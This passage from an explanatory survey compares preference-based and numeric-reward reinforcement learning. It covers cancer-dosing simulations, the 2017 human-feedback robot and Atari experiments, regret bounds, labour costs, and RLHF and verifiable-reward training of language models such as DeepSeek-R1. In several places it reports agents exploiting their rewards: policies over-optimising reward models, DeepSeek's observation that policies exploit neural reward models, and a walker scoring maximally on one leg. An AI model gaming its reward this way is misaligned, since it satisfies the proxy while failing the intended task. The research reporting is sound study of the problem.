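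*Reinforcement Learning Design for Cancer Clinical Trials* (Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng, 2009) proposed using reinforcement learning to find treatment rules suited to individual patients, and illustrated the method with a simulation. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the reward needed four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for the patient's death, and Zhao and colleagues observed that these choices strongly influenced the results. With death scored at −60, each extra percentage point of risk of death lowers the expected reward by 0.6, so the agent will accept that risk for any improvement in tumour size or well-being that scores more than 0.6.

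#### The cancer study without a reward

Fürnkranz and colleagues took over the simulated patients and replaced the reward with comparisons. A patient's state consists of the tumour size Y and the toxicity X, which measures how much the chemotherapy has harmed the patient. Each month for six months, the agent chooses a dose D, and the state changes by

change in Y = 0.15 × max(X, X₀) − 1.2 × (D − 0.5), as long as Y is above 0

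change in X = 0.1 × max(Y, Y₀) + 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

where X₀ and Y₀ are the starting values. Take a patient with a tumour of size 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5. A full dose of 1 shrinks the tumour by 0.525 and raises toxicity by 0.75. A low dose of 0.1 lets the tumour grow by 0.555 and lowers toxicity by 0.33.

The risk of death depends on the sum of the two, with a monthly *hazard rate* of exp(−4 + Y + X). If the sum stays at 2 for a month, the chance of death is about 13 per cent; at 4, it is about 63 per cent. In the example, both doses raise the sum by 0.225 because the dose terms cancel. In the short run, then, changing the dose mostly increases one harm while reducing the other. The dose can lower the risk of death later on, above all by eliminating the tumour, which never returns in this model once it reaches zero.

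The comparison rule for two courses of treatment has three parts:

- If the patient survives one and dies in the other, survival is better.
- If the patient dies in both, they are incomparable.
- If the patient survives both, one is at least as good as the other when neither its highest toxicity nor its final tumour size is greater. If each is better on one measure, they are incomparable.

No number expresses how bad death is, or how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth. The result is a partial order.

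The researchers simulated 1,000 patients for training, with starting values drawn at random between 0 and 2. They allowed four doses: 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. In each sampled state, they tested every pair of doses with ten pairs of roll-outs and recorded a preference when one dose won significantly more often. They then trained classifiers on these preferences, as in their other case study, and repeated the process for up to ten rounds.

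They then tested the learned policy on 200 new patients, against four policies that always give the same dose and one that picks doses at random. None of the six beat another on both toxicity and tumour size, which is unsurprising when the two conflict. However, randomly assigning each patient one of the constant doses could beat the random policy on both measures, while no such assignment could match the learned policy. The learned policy also had the best average rank for survival, by a statistically significant margin.

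The study did not test the learned policy against one trained with the −60 reward, so it shows only that an agent can learn a sensible treatment without that number. A short program made the comparisons instead of a doctor, which was possible because the simulation records exactly what happens to each patient.

The rule also doesn't guarantee that the agent will prefer the dose with the higher survival rate. It puts survival first in each comparison, but the agent chooses between doses by counting wins. Suppose one dose keeps 90 per cent of patients alive and another keeps 85 per cent alive, but survivors of the second always have less toxicity and smaller tumours. The second dose wins whenever its patient survives, which is 85 per cent of the time, while the first wins only 13.5 per cent of the time. The agent would therefore prefer the second dose, even though fewer patients survive on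 it. The danger is smaller in this simulation because a dose that improves one measure tends to worsen the other, and neither dose wins such comparisons.

#### A finite penalty again

Xu and colleagues worked with the same cancer model but used the Bradley–Terry model to fit a utility function to the comparisons. Their rule was also a program. Two agents treated each simulated patient, and the learner compared the results. The table gives averages over ten training runs in which survival was the only goal.

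| Method | Patients who survived | Final tumour size plus toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | 17.8% | 2.23 |
| Best constant dose | 19.9% | 2.22 |
| The method of Fürnkranz and colleagues | 21.8% | 2.21 |
| Hand-written reward, +1 for survival and −1 for death | 27.0% | 1.16 |
| Utilities learned from comparisons | 31.5% | 0.46 |

Results were also more consistent with the learned utilities, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.4 percentage points, against 3.0 for the hand-written reward. Xu and colleagues then varied the hand-written scores for survival and death between 1 and 100. The best scores differed across three runs with different random seeds, so a designer would have had no single correct setting to look up.

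The utility function is itself a numeric reward, and it gives death a finite value. In the tests, treatments that ended in death had a learned return close to 0, and those that ended in survival usually had a much higher return. The comparisons do not determine how much higher. If survival is always preferred to death, a wider gap always fits the answers slightly better, so the gap's final size depends on the network and the length of training. Nobody has to choose or defend a figure like −60, but training still produces an equivalent figure inside the network.

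### Trade-offs between objectives

Where a task has several measurable objectives, the usual practice is to multiply each by a weight and add them up. A 2025 simulation of radiotherapy, *Optimal Fractionation Scheduling for Radiotherapy Treatments with Reinforcement Learning, Tumor Growth Modeling and Outcome Modeling*, gives the agent a reward of

r = −d/400 + (c − 5h)/100,000

where d is the radiation dose in grays, c the number of cancer cells killed and h the number of healthy cells killed. One healthy cell thus counts as much as five cancer cells, and one gray as much as 250. The study took the formula from earlier work. A doctor might accept these rates or find them absurd, but few could have supplied them.

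A doctor doesn't have to name such a weight, because her comparisons can set limits on it, just as they do on the spill penalty. Suppose she compares treatments with equal doses. If she prefers killing 1,000 cancer cells and 150 healthy ones to killing 1,400 cancer cells and 250 healthy ones, then sparing one healthy cell is worth more to her than killing 4 cancer cells. If she also prefers killing 2,000 cancer cells and 300 healthy ones to killing 1,300 and 200, then it is worth less to her than killing 7.

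Without comparisons, the designer tries out weights and inspects the resulting policies. Xu and colleagues tried 37 combinations of the weights 1, 2, 4 and 8 for survival, tumour size and toxicity. Many of the policies led to small tumours or low toxicity, but most patients died. Agents trained on comparisons prioritised survival because the comparison rule ranked it first. When toxicity and tumour size were separate goals, these agents had the highest survival rates, but one of the two was lower than with other methods and the other was higher. A utility function always sets a trade-off between such goals, even if no expert has chosen one.

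Incomparable pairs therefore need careful handling. When survival was the only goal, about four-fifths of the pairs in Xu and colleagues' data had the same outcome for both treatments, usually death. If the learner ignored these pairs, it learned spurious strong preferences between the two treatments, and the agent saved few patients. When it recorded them as ties (0.5), survival rose above 30 per cent. Ties were correct here because two deaths are equally bad when only survival counts. If a doctor refuses to weigh toxicity against tumour size, however, recording a tie would be a mistake, as the contradictory ties in the water example showed.

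Preferences also leave disagreement between experts unresolved. According to Xu and colleagues, doctors judge a treatment by survival and side effects, patients also by cost and time, and insurers by what the plan covers. Pooling their comparisons yields a single set of weights that may suit none of them. A numeric reward does not settle the disagreement either, but its weights are written down, so those who disagree with them can see them and object.

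### What numbers do better

One advantage of numeric rewards is that people can inspect them. Wirth and colleagues call a reward function a "transferable and compact" definition of the task. A doctor can read the radiotherapy formula in a minute and question the factor of 5. The same judgement is harder to inspect in a utility function fitted by a neural network, where it is spread over thousands of parameters.

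Some tasks also have a natural numeric reward. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention the time people spend waiting for an elevator and the distance covered by a robot that is learning to walk. An expert is unlikely to judge waiting time more accurately than a clock can measure it. The formula also transfers easily to other buildings, because "minus the total waiting time" means the same with 6 floors as with 60. A utility function learned in the 6-floor building may not account for express elevators in the taller one.

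Learned utilities can transfer to some extent. Xu and colleagues trained a utility function on simulated sepsis patients whose blood purification lasted two hours, then used it for four-hour treatments. At the start of learning, more patients survived under this agent than under one that learned its utilities from scratch. But the two tasks were similar, and the drawer experiments show that a utility function can badly mislead an agent that departs from familiar behaviour.

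Preferences also take more effort to collect than rewards computed by a formula. One run of the insulin simulation lasts 5,760 steps. A formula scores every step with almost no computation, while an expert who compares two runs has to take in 11,520 steps to give one answer.

#### Repairing a reward with comparisons

A designer can also keep the numeric reward and use comparisons to correct it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from a flawed reward r and learn a correction g, so that the agent maximises r + g. In each round, the expert compares trajectories from the agent's current policy with trajectories from a *reference policy*, such as an older controller or an imitation of human drivers. The learner fits g with the usual cross-entropy loss and two extra terms. The first keeps g near zero on pairs that r ranks correctly. For pairs that r ranks wrongly, the second keeps g near zero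 on the trajectory the expert prefers.

The water carrier example shows why the last term matters. Suppose the designer has set the spill penalty to 3, so routes A, B and C have returns of −9, −12 and −20, and the robot takes A. The reference policy takes C, and the expert answers C ≻ A. The learner could fit this answer by raising C by 12, to −8, but the robot would then take the long route C. If the learner instead lowers A by 12, to −21, the robot takes B, which the expert likes best. The last term favours lowering A. It reflects the assumption that flawed rewards usually overvalue bad behaviour, and its weight decreases during training in case the assumption is false.

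In the traffic, insulin, pandemic and tomato simulations, this method matched or beat every alternative within the number of comparisons allowed. One alternative, learning a utility function from scratch, sometimes caught up after many more comparisons. In the tomato, traffic and pandemic tasks, the alternatives' performance fluctuated or got worse as comparisons accumulated, and without the true reward to check against, nobody would know when to stop collecting them. The repaired rewards led to better policies than the reference policy in all four tasks, and the method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random.

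Each result is an average of only three training runs. A program with access to the true reward made all the comparisons, whereas a person would find it hard to compare two insulin records of 5,760 steps each. Longer training on the repaired reward did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but in the insulin task the patient's results eventually got worse, so even a repaired reward can be optimised too far.

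## Preference-trained agents measured against reward-trained agents

To find out how much an agent loses by learning from comparisons, researchers usually choose a task that already has a numeric reward. They train one agent on the reward and another on comparisons, then score both with the reward. Christiano and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind in 2017, on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games.

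### The 2017 experiments

The experiments used the three parallel processes described earlier, with clips of one or two seconds. Each task required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Most of the people judging the clips were hired workers who knew nothing about the algorithm, but they had written instructions. For a one-legged hopping robot, the instructions were to prefer movement to the right and to use height as a tie-breaker. The workers played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it.

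The researchers also had to remove clues to the goal from the tasks. Many simulators end an episode when the robot falls over, which provides a hint even to an agent that receives no reward. Christiano and colleagues removed these endings and put a penalty in the hidden reward instead, so the agent had to learn from the answers that falling was bad. In the Atari games, they covered the score with a black rectangle. They also removed the usual penalty for large torques (twisting forces in the joints) from the robots' rewards, because torques aren't visible in a video. This made the test fairer to the human judges, but in a real application, the need to penalize something people can't see would be a reason to write a reward formula.

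On each task, some agents learned from the true reward, some from human answers, and some from a simulated expert that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 answers nearly matched those trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. Human answers were usually slightly less effective than simulated ones, and depending on the task, it took up to twice as many to get the same result.

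With 1,400 simulated answers, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is surprising, because the simulated expert's answers were based only on that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned utilities guided the agent better because they were higher for any behaviour usually followed by high rewards. In the published version, they add that the cause may instead be a change in the scale of the rewards or the incentive for varied actions. In that case, the advantage would have little to do with preferences.

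The Atari games were harder. The table shows how agents trained on simulated answers compared with agents trained on the true reward.

| Game | Result with simulated answers |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, with 3,300 answers |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders | Never equal, but often finished the first level |
| Breakout | Never equal; scored 20 points, or 50 with enough answers |
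| Enduro | Learned with difficulty, as did the agent with the true reward |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many simulated answers these agents received. One sentence gives 350, 700 and 1,400, the same numbers as for the robots, but the results mention 3,300 and the follow-up tests used 5,500. The smaller numbers are probably left over from the passage on robots.

People gave 5,500 answers for each game. On most games, the resulting agents did as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of simulated answers, and often about as well as agents trained on 40 per cent fewer. Christiano and colleagues mention human error and disagreement between workers as possible reasons for the shortfall. Workers also answered at an uneven pace, so many of their answers could concern a narrow range of situations.

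### Where people did better and where they failed

Human answers clearly beat simulated ones on one task, in which a robot called Ant had to move to the right. The reward formula included a bonus for staying upright, whereas the written guidance told workers to prefer a robot that stood upright, then one whose body was higher, and to consider speed only as a tie-breaker. This order guided the agent better than the bonus did. The researchers had chosen the order, so the improvement came partly from a better description of the task. A larger bonus might have achieved the same result, but the researchers would have had to find the right size by trial and error.

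In the racing game Enduro, the player scores by overtaking other cars. An agent that starts with random steering rarely overtakes anyone, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from. Workers tended to prefer clips in which the car made some progress towards the next one, even if it did not get past, so their answers guided the agent long before it could score. The resulting agent outperformed one that learned from the true reward with the same algorithm, A3C. DeepMind's post about the experiments, *Learning through human feedback*, describes the result as superhuman, but the scores were only comparable to those of DQN, another standard algorithm that uses the true reward. The workers' answers made up for A3C's poor exploration, but this does not mean that the game's own reward was inadequate.

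In Qbert, the player hops between blocks to change their colour. An agent trained on human answers never finished the first level, but one trained on simulated answers eventually came close to the true-reward result, so the difficulty seems to have been in the human judgements. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate. That does not explain Breakout, where even an agent trained on error-free answers did worse than one trained on the true reward, and the paper gives no other explanation. DeepMind states that the method "failed to work at all" on both games.

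The researchers also trained three behaviours for which no reward existed, and answered the questions themselves. The backflip took about 900 answers. A simulated cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 answers, and an Enduro driver learned to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them after about 1,300, though changes in the background scenery confused it. The researchers had no reward scores to compare for these behaviours, so the evidence of success is video.

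Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, while the other results are averages of five runs for the robot tasks and three for Atari. Training on learned utilities was unstable, so one unusually good or bad run could change the conclusion about a game. For two of the eight robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the answers because time was short. The human results therefore support the general claim that a few hundred or a few thousand answers can be enough to train agents on such tasks, but they are weak evidence about any particular task.

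### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues then changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using simulated answers throughout. The most instructive change was to collect all the answers at the start of training, which produced agents that did poorly. As an agent improves, it reaches situations that were rare in its early play, where a utility function fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The early clips presumably contained many examples of losing points and few of winning them, because a beginner loses nearly every point.

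Another variant of the experiment tests numbers against preferences more directly than the main one does. The simulated expert reported the exact total reward of each clip instead of naming the better of two, and the learner fitted its utilities to these totals by minimising the squared error. The rest of the loop stayed the same. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than exact totals, even though the totals contain strictly more information.

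The likely reason is that the rewards varied widely in size. Suppose one clip has a total reward of 900 and another a total of 2. An error of 10 per cent on the first adds 8,100 to the squared error, while predicting 5 instead of 2 for the second adds only 9, so training mainly reduces errors on the large totals. With comparisons, the learner only has to score the better clip higher. In the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced nearly every reward to its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

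They also tried single frames instead of clips on the robot tasks, and found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips provided more information per answer but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond that, their response time grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips for which this proportion held, which were one to two seconds long.

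### Later tests

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of answers needed with two changes. Before asking anything, the agent practises reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so the first clips show more than random movement. The agent also keeps all its past experience and rescores it whenever the utility function changes, so it can use SAC, a standard algorithm that needs less practice because it learns from old experience, without learning from outdated utilities.

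On three tasks where simulated animals and figures walk or run, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward after receiving 1,400 answers. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match its counterpart trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six robot-arm tasks. These results are averages over ten runs, and a program with access to the true reward gave all the answers.

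The PEBBLE researchers then acted as the experts for some new behaviours. They taught the one-legged robot to backflip with 50 answers, compared with 900 in the 2017 study, but neither study scored the flips, so their quality may differ. A two-legged figure trained on the true reward, the benchmark's formula, learned to walk on one leg and still got the maximum score. With 200 human answers, it learned to walk on both legs. Scoring agents only by the formula could not have detected this improvement.

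Matching the true reward becomes harder when answers can be wrong. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, proposed a standard test that divides the average return of a preference-trained agent by that of an agent trained on the true reward:

normalised return = return with preferences / return with the true reward

A value of 1 means the agent lost nothing by learning from preferences. The test covers two walking tasks, measured by returns, and two robot-arm tasks, measured by success rates. One simulated expert gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, another errs according to the Bradley–Terry model, and a third pays most attention to the end of a clip. Two others make no mistakes but can decline to name a winner. One calls close clips equal, and the other skips pairs in which both clips are bad.

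PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method both did fairly well when every answer was correct, but often did poorly when some answers could be wrong. On the hardest walking task, an expert who could call clips equal or skip a pair was more useful than one who always picked the better clip. Lee and colleagues concluded that the field needed algorithms that tolerate errors, and that earlier tests with perfect answers were unrealistic.

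#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *PrefO2O* that their agents match or exceed SAC trained on the true reward, without any human preferences for the task being learned. Graduate students and staff instead compared 100 pairs of trajectories on each of a few related tasks. The system learned what the preferred trajectories had in common, then generated its own preferences for the new task by matching new pairs of trajectories with old ones. When the related tasks used a different robot, performance dropped by only 5 to 15 percentage points.

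The SAC agent started from nothing, while the preference-trained agent started with utilities learned on similar tasks, so this result does not show that preferences are better than rewards. If the SAC agent had first trained on those tasks with their true rewards, it might have kept its lead. According to the paper's summary, its method also matches methods trained on real human feedback, but the strongest preference-based method in the comparison received answers computed from the true reward. The only competing method with human answers about the new task had just 100 of them and performed poorly everywhere. The main results are learning curves averaged over five runs.

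When agents learn from a fixed dataset and few comparisons, performance varies greatly between tasks. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested several methods on eight robot-arm tasks. With 100 comparisons, the standard method succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts at pulling a lever and in under 2 per cent at closing a box. It averaged 45 per cent over the eight tasks, and doubling the comparisons did not improve that average. Their own method gives more weight to the steps in a segment that resemble a demonstration. It averaged 62 per cent with 100 comparisons and 69 per cent with 200, but the demonstration came from an agent trained on the true reward.

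Gao and colleagues avoided D4RL, a popular collection of recorded trajectories, because earlier work had found that agents can earn high returns on it even when trained with incorrect rewards. If most of the recorded behaviour is good, an agent can presumably do well by staying close to it. A high score is then weak evidence that the learned utilities are good, so there is reason to distrust comparisons that lack a wrong-reward or imitation baseline.

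Two 2026 studies described earlier are less favourable to preference-trained agents than the learning curves in *PrefO2O*. Bakshi and Bose's planner earned a clearly lower return at opening a drawer when it used utilities learned from human answers than when it used the true reward. Katkuri and colleagues' agents, trained on a vision-language model's answers, fell far short of the oracle baseline at pressing a button. Neither study is large, but both suggest that preference-trained agents do not reliably match agents given the true reward when the answers come from a person or a model instead of the reward itself.

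### Why a simulated expert favours the method

In most of these tests, a program chose between clips by comparing their hidden returns. This makes the problem easier because the program adds up the rewards in each clip, exactly as the learner assumes, and a utility function that explains all its answers is certain to exist. A person may not judge clips by adding up rewards, and there may be no utility function that explains all of that person's answers.

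The program also detects differences that no person could see. If two clips of a robot arm have returns of 10.00 and 10.01, it picks the second every time. Bakshi and Bose's planner needed comparisons between nearly identical attempts, which their human judge could not make. The program can also take account of torques, which Christiano and colleagues had to remove from the reward for the sake of human judges.

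A simulated expert puts the method at a disadvantage in one respect, because it judges behavior only by the reward formula. It can't favor a two-legged walk over a one-legged walk if the formula scores them equally, or give credit for getting closer to overtaking a car if the formula counts only overtaking. It therefore can't provide the improvements that people brought to Ant and Enduro. A test with simulated answers probably overstates how easily an agent learns from a person, and it also leaves out the main reason to ask a person, which is that people can judge qualities the formula doesn't score.

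### How much an answer can reveal

In one of the 2017 Atari runs, a standard agent received a reward at each of 50 million steps, while the preference-based agent received 5,500 answers from the expert, or about one per 9,100 steps. If the expert must pick a winner, each answer carries at most one bit of information, so all 5,500 would fit in less than 700 bytes.

An answer usually carries less than one bit. One that the learner could already predict with 99 per cent confidence adds at most 0.08 bits. If the expert gives the wrong answer at random 10 per cent of the time, as one of the simulated experts in *B-Pref* does, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, so even an ideal learner would need about twice as many. Rewards can be just as predictable as answers. A robot that has received −1 for each of its first hundred steps learns almost nothing from another −1. Counting steps and answers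 therefore exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of feedback.

#### A limit on regret

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, calculate how much an agent loses while it learns from one-bit answers. As in dueling posterior sampling, the agent runs two policies, π₁ and π₂, in each of T trials, and both count towards the regret. With π* as the best policy, the regret of one trial is

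J(π*) − (J(π₁) + J(π₂)) / 2

With a spill penalty of 15, route B is worth −12 and route A is worth −21. A trial that compares them has a regret of −12 − (−16.5) = 4.5. A trial that runs B twice has no regret, but the agent learns nothing about the expert from it.

The guarantee assumes finitely many states and actions, and trials that all have the same length, H. It also assumes that the expert's utility is a weighted sum of d features of the whole trajectory, such as its number of steps and spills, and that the expert's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The agent knows the features but not the weights, and both have a known maximum size. The features don't have to be sums over single steps, so the result also covers the expert who dislikes weaving, whose preferences no Markov reward could represent.

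If the agent does not know how the environment behaves, its total regret over T trials is at most about

(√d + H² + |S|) · √(dT) + √(|S| · |A| · T · H)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and "about" leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. If the agent does know the environment, a simpler bound applies, which grows in proportion to H, d and √T. In both cases the total grows with √T, so the average loss per trial shrinks with 1/√T. Halving it takes four times as many trials.

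The proof also uses a quantity κ (kappa), which does not appear in this formula. κ is the largest value of 1 divided by the slope of the logistic curve, and the agent's margin of error for the weights grows in proportion to it. The utilities of A and B differ by 9, and at that difference the slope is so small that κ is at least 8,100. κ thus accounts for the difficulty, described earlier, of measuring a large difference in utility when the expert almost never errs.

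#### Comparisons, totals and single steps

Is it the comparison that makes learning harder, or the lack of feedback on single steps? Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, provide a way to separate the two. They first consider an agent that receives one number at the end of each trajectory, its total reward. Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after about

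C · d · H³ / ε²

trajectories, where returns lie between 0 and 1, H is again the length of a trajectory, and d now measures the complexity of the functions the agent can learn. The factor C, the *coverability*, measures how many different places the possible policies can lead to. For the robot with three routes it is 3, because a set of trips divided equally among the routes contains a third as many trips along each route as a policy that always takes it.

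Replacing the totals with comparisons between two trajectories under the Bradley–Terry model gives an equivalent guarantee. Using comparisons therefore does not fundamentally worsen the result, although the constants may differ.

Giving up feedback on single steps can be far more harmful. Chen and colleagues construct a problem with only two steps and a fully known environment. Existing algorithms solve it after about d²/ε² trials when they receive a reward at each step, but when only the total is available, any algorithm needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with d. Comparisons of whole trajectories contain less information than the two totals, so learning from them should be subject to the same difficulty. This is consistent with the 2017 finding that, on the robot tasks, comparisons of clips worked at least as well as exact totals for the same clips. It is also a reason to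 show people short clips, since fewer steps could then have caused their answer.

Chen and colleagues also show in the same paper that the usual practice of fitting a utility function first and then using it to improve the policy can fail completely in the worst case when utility is a total of rewards. The fitted rewards can keep the agent in a region where further trips provide no information that would correct them. The paper's algorithm avoids this by choosing the rewards and the values together, with a bonus for choices that make the best achievable return look high. The agent then either earns that return or discovers that the estimate was wrong. For environments that involve chance, however, the calculation is too demanding for ordinary use, so the practical methods in this field still lack a guarantee against this failure.

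### What the answers cost

These guarantees do not establish how much human time a task will take. They count trajectories or trials as if every answer took the same effort, whether the expert reviews two seconds of a video game or two courses of medical treatment. In *Dueling RL*, the expert also has to answer after every trial, while the people in the 2017 experiments saw less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. The formulas also omit constants, so a bound of 1/ε² could mean a thousand answers or a billion.

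How fast the number of answers grows is still a useful warning. Suppose an agent needs 700 answers to get within a certain distance of the best policy. If the number really grows with 1/ε², getting ten times closer takes 70,000 answers. At four seconds each, the human time rises from 47 minutes to 78 hours. The 1/ε² growth also applies to rewards at every step, but a formula can score the extra steps with almost no extra human time.

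Christiano and colleagues estimated that, in their Atari experiments, a day of training cost about $25 in computing and 5,000 answers cost about $36 in labour, based on five hours at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of answers further would have diminishing returns, because computing already cost nearly as much as labour. Training an agent on the true reward requires the computing but not the answers, so using preferences raised the cost of a run from about $25 to about $61.

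Reward-based training requires somebody to write the reward formula, which took two hours for the backflip, but a team can then reuse the formula for any number of training runs. Ten preference-based runs, each with new human answers, would cost about $360 in labour. The team could save most of this by reusing the first run's answers, but this is risky if those answers do not cover the agent's later behaviour, as the endless Pong rallies show.

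The $36 cost also depends on finding people who can judge a clip in a few seconds and will work for the minimum wage. If a doctor needed five minutes to compare two courses of treatment, 5,000 comparisons would take 417 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work.

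## Preferences and checkable rewards in language-model training

Developers of language models run the preference loop on text. The model is the policy, the user's prompt is the starting state, and the answer, which the model writes one token at a time, is the trajectory. The expert is a person or another model that reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers also train language models on numeric rewards from a program that checks the answer to a math problem or runs tests on code.

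### The preference loop for text

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes two ways to define the actions. Either each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, or the whole answer is a single action. In both cases the next state is just the old text with the new text added, so the only randomness comes from the policy. This is why direct preference optimisation suits single answers but fails on a slippery floor, where the same action can lead to different states. Longer conversations also have random transitions, since the model cannot determine what the user will write next. Lambert adds that the reward usually arrives once, for the complete answer, and is not discounted.

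*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the usual process into four stages:

1. Developers take a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it to imitate good answers. This is *supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT.
2. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward model to their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that its answers score higher, without letting it move too far from the SFT model.
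4. The developers evaluate the result, collect new failures and repeat the process.

The usual objective for the third stage is the one from which direct preference optimisation was derived, with the SFT model as the reference policy. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) writes it for text as follows:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer from the current policy π, and r is the reward model's score. Suppose β is 0.5 and the policy is 20 times as likely as the SFT model to give a certain answer. The penalty is 0.5 × log 20, or about 1.5, which reduces a score of 3 to about 1.5. The penalty discourages strange text that happens to score well. It seems to matter less for robots. When Assmus and colleagues used a KL penalty in their simulated robot tasks, it worked no better than PPO's limit on each update.

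The comparisons for one language model usually come from many people, so the reward model can have the same problem as the robot shared by the cleaner, the nurse and the cook.

### Over-optimisation of reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful measurement of what happens when a policy is optimised too far against a reward model. The researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised a policy against a small model, the score the large model gave the policy's outputs rose and then fell. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that fit the policy directly to preferences, without a separate reward model.

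Neither study established how far a given number of comparisons allows a policy to move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence allowed, and p the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt, then the average improvement over the starting policy is at most

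σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The term with K limits how selective the policy can be. Picking the best of N answers gives a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N. For N = 16 this is 1.8, so the formula allows an improvement of up to 1.9σ. The best of 16 normally distributed values is on average 1.8σ above the mean, slightly below that limit.

The term with M limits what the policy can learn. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, about 2pM of which suit the prompt. Even an exact ranking of those answers can only help the policy find the best of them.

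If p is 1 per cent, 100,000 comparisons give a second term of 7.6 and a limit of 3.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit by only about 14 per cent, to 4.4σ. The formula can also help set the KL budget, K. With 100,000 comparisons, a K below 7.6 would leave some of the data unused, while a K above it would add risk with no prospect of a better result.

In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters compared up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from its choices. The formula, which predicts that improvement grows with the square root of log M, accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. No people took part, so the experiments don't show whether training on people's choices would follow the same curve. The formula predicts that improvement will level off, but not whether performance will then decline,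 as it did in the 2022 experiments. That depends on the mistakes of the particular reward model.

### Rewards that a program can check

When a program can check whether an answer is right, developers can use it in place of the reward model. This method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). It is standard reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, as in the water carrier example, where the agent receives a reward only when it arrives.

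The best-known example from 2025 is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained a base model directly on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. In mathematics, the model had to give its final answer in a fixed format so that a program could compare it with the known answer. The researchers checked code with a compiler and a set of test cases. The model also received an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but none for the content of the reasoning. It could write up to 65,536 tokens before its answer was checked.

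The algorithm, GRPO, samples 16 answers to each question and compares each answer's reward r with the others:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the layout reward is the same for all, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Doubling all the rewards or adding a constant to them leaves the advantages unchanged, so the algorithm uses the rewards only to compare answers within the group. When every answer is wrong, the program gives all of them the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question, whereas an expert who has to pick the best answer may pick the most convincing mistake.

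During training, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, above the average human competitor's. The run had 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million in total. Scoring them at one minute each would take a person about 44 years of full-time work. A reward model could also have scored them quickly, but DeepSeek had observed that policies exploit neural reward models in large-scale training, and retraining those models would have required more compute and made the process more complex.

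Because the program was reliable, the policy could also move further from its starting point. DeepSeek set the penalty coefficient β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty never kept the policy close to where it began. A reward model may give an unusual answer a high score by mistake, but when the program rewards an unusual proof, the final number is correct even if the reasoning is flawed.

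These advantages help explain why the method spread in 2025. It needs problems with known answers and a lot of computing power, but no new human judgements during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists extensions of the method to reading text in images, counting objects and locating them, all of which have a definite answer to check.

### Combining the two signals

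R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weaker at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, in several stages. The table gives its results after each stage. AIME and the programming contest Codeforces have answers that a program can check. In AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, another language model compares R1's answers with those of a third model, so these scores measure preferences.

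| Stage just completed | AIME (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval (%) | ArenaHard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on thousands of conversational examples | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, mainly on checkable rewards | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on both signals | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

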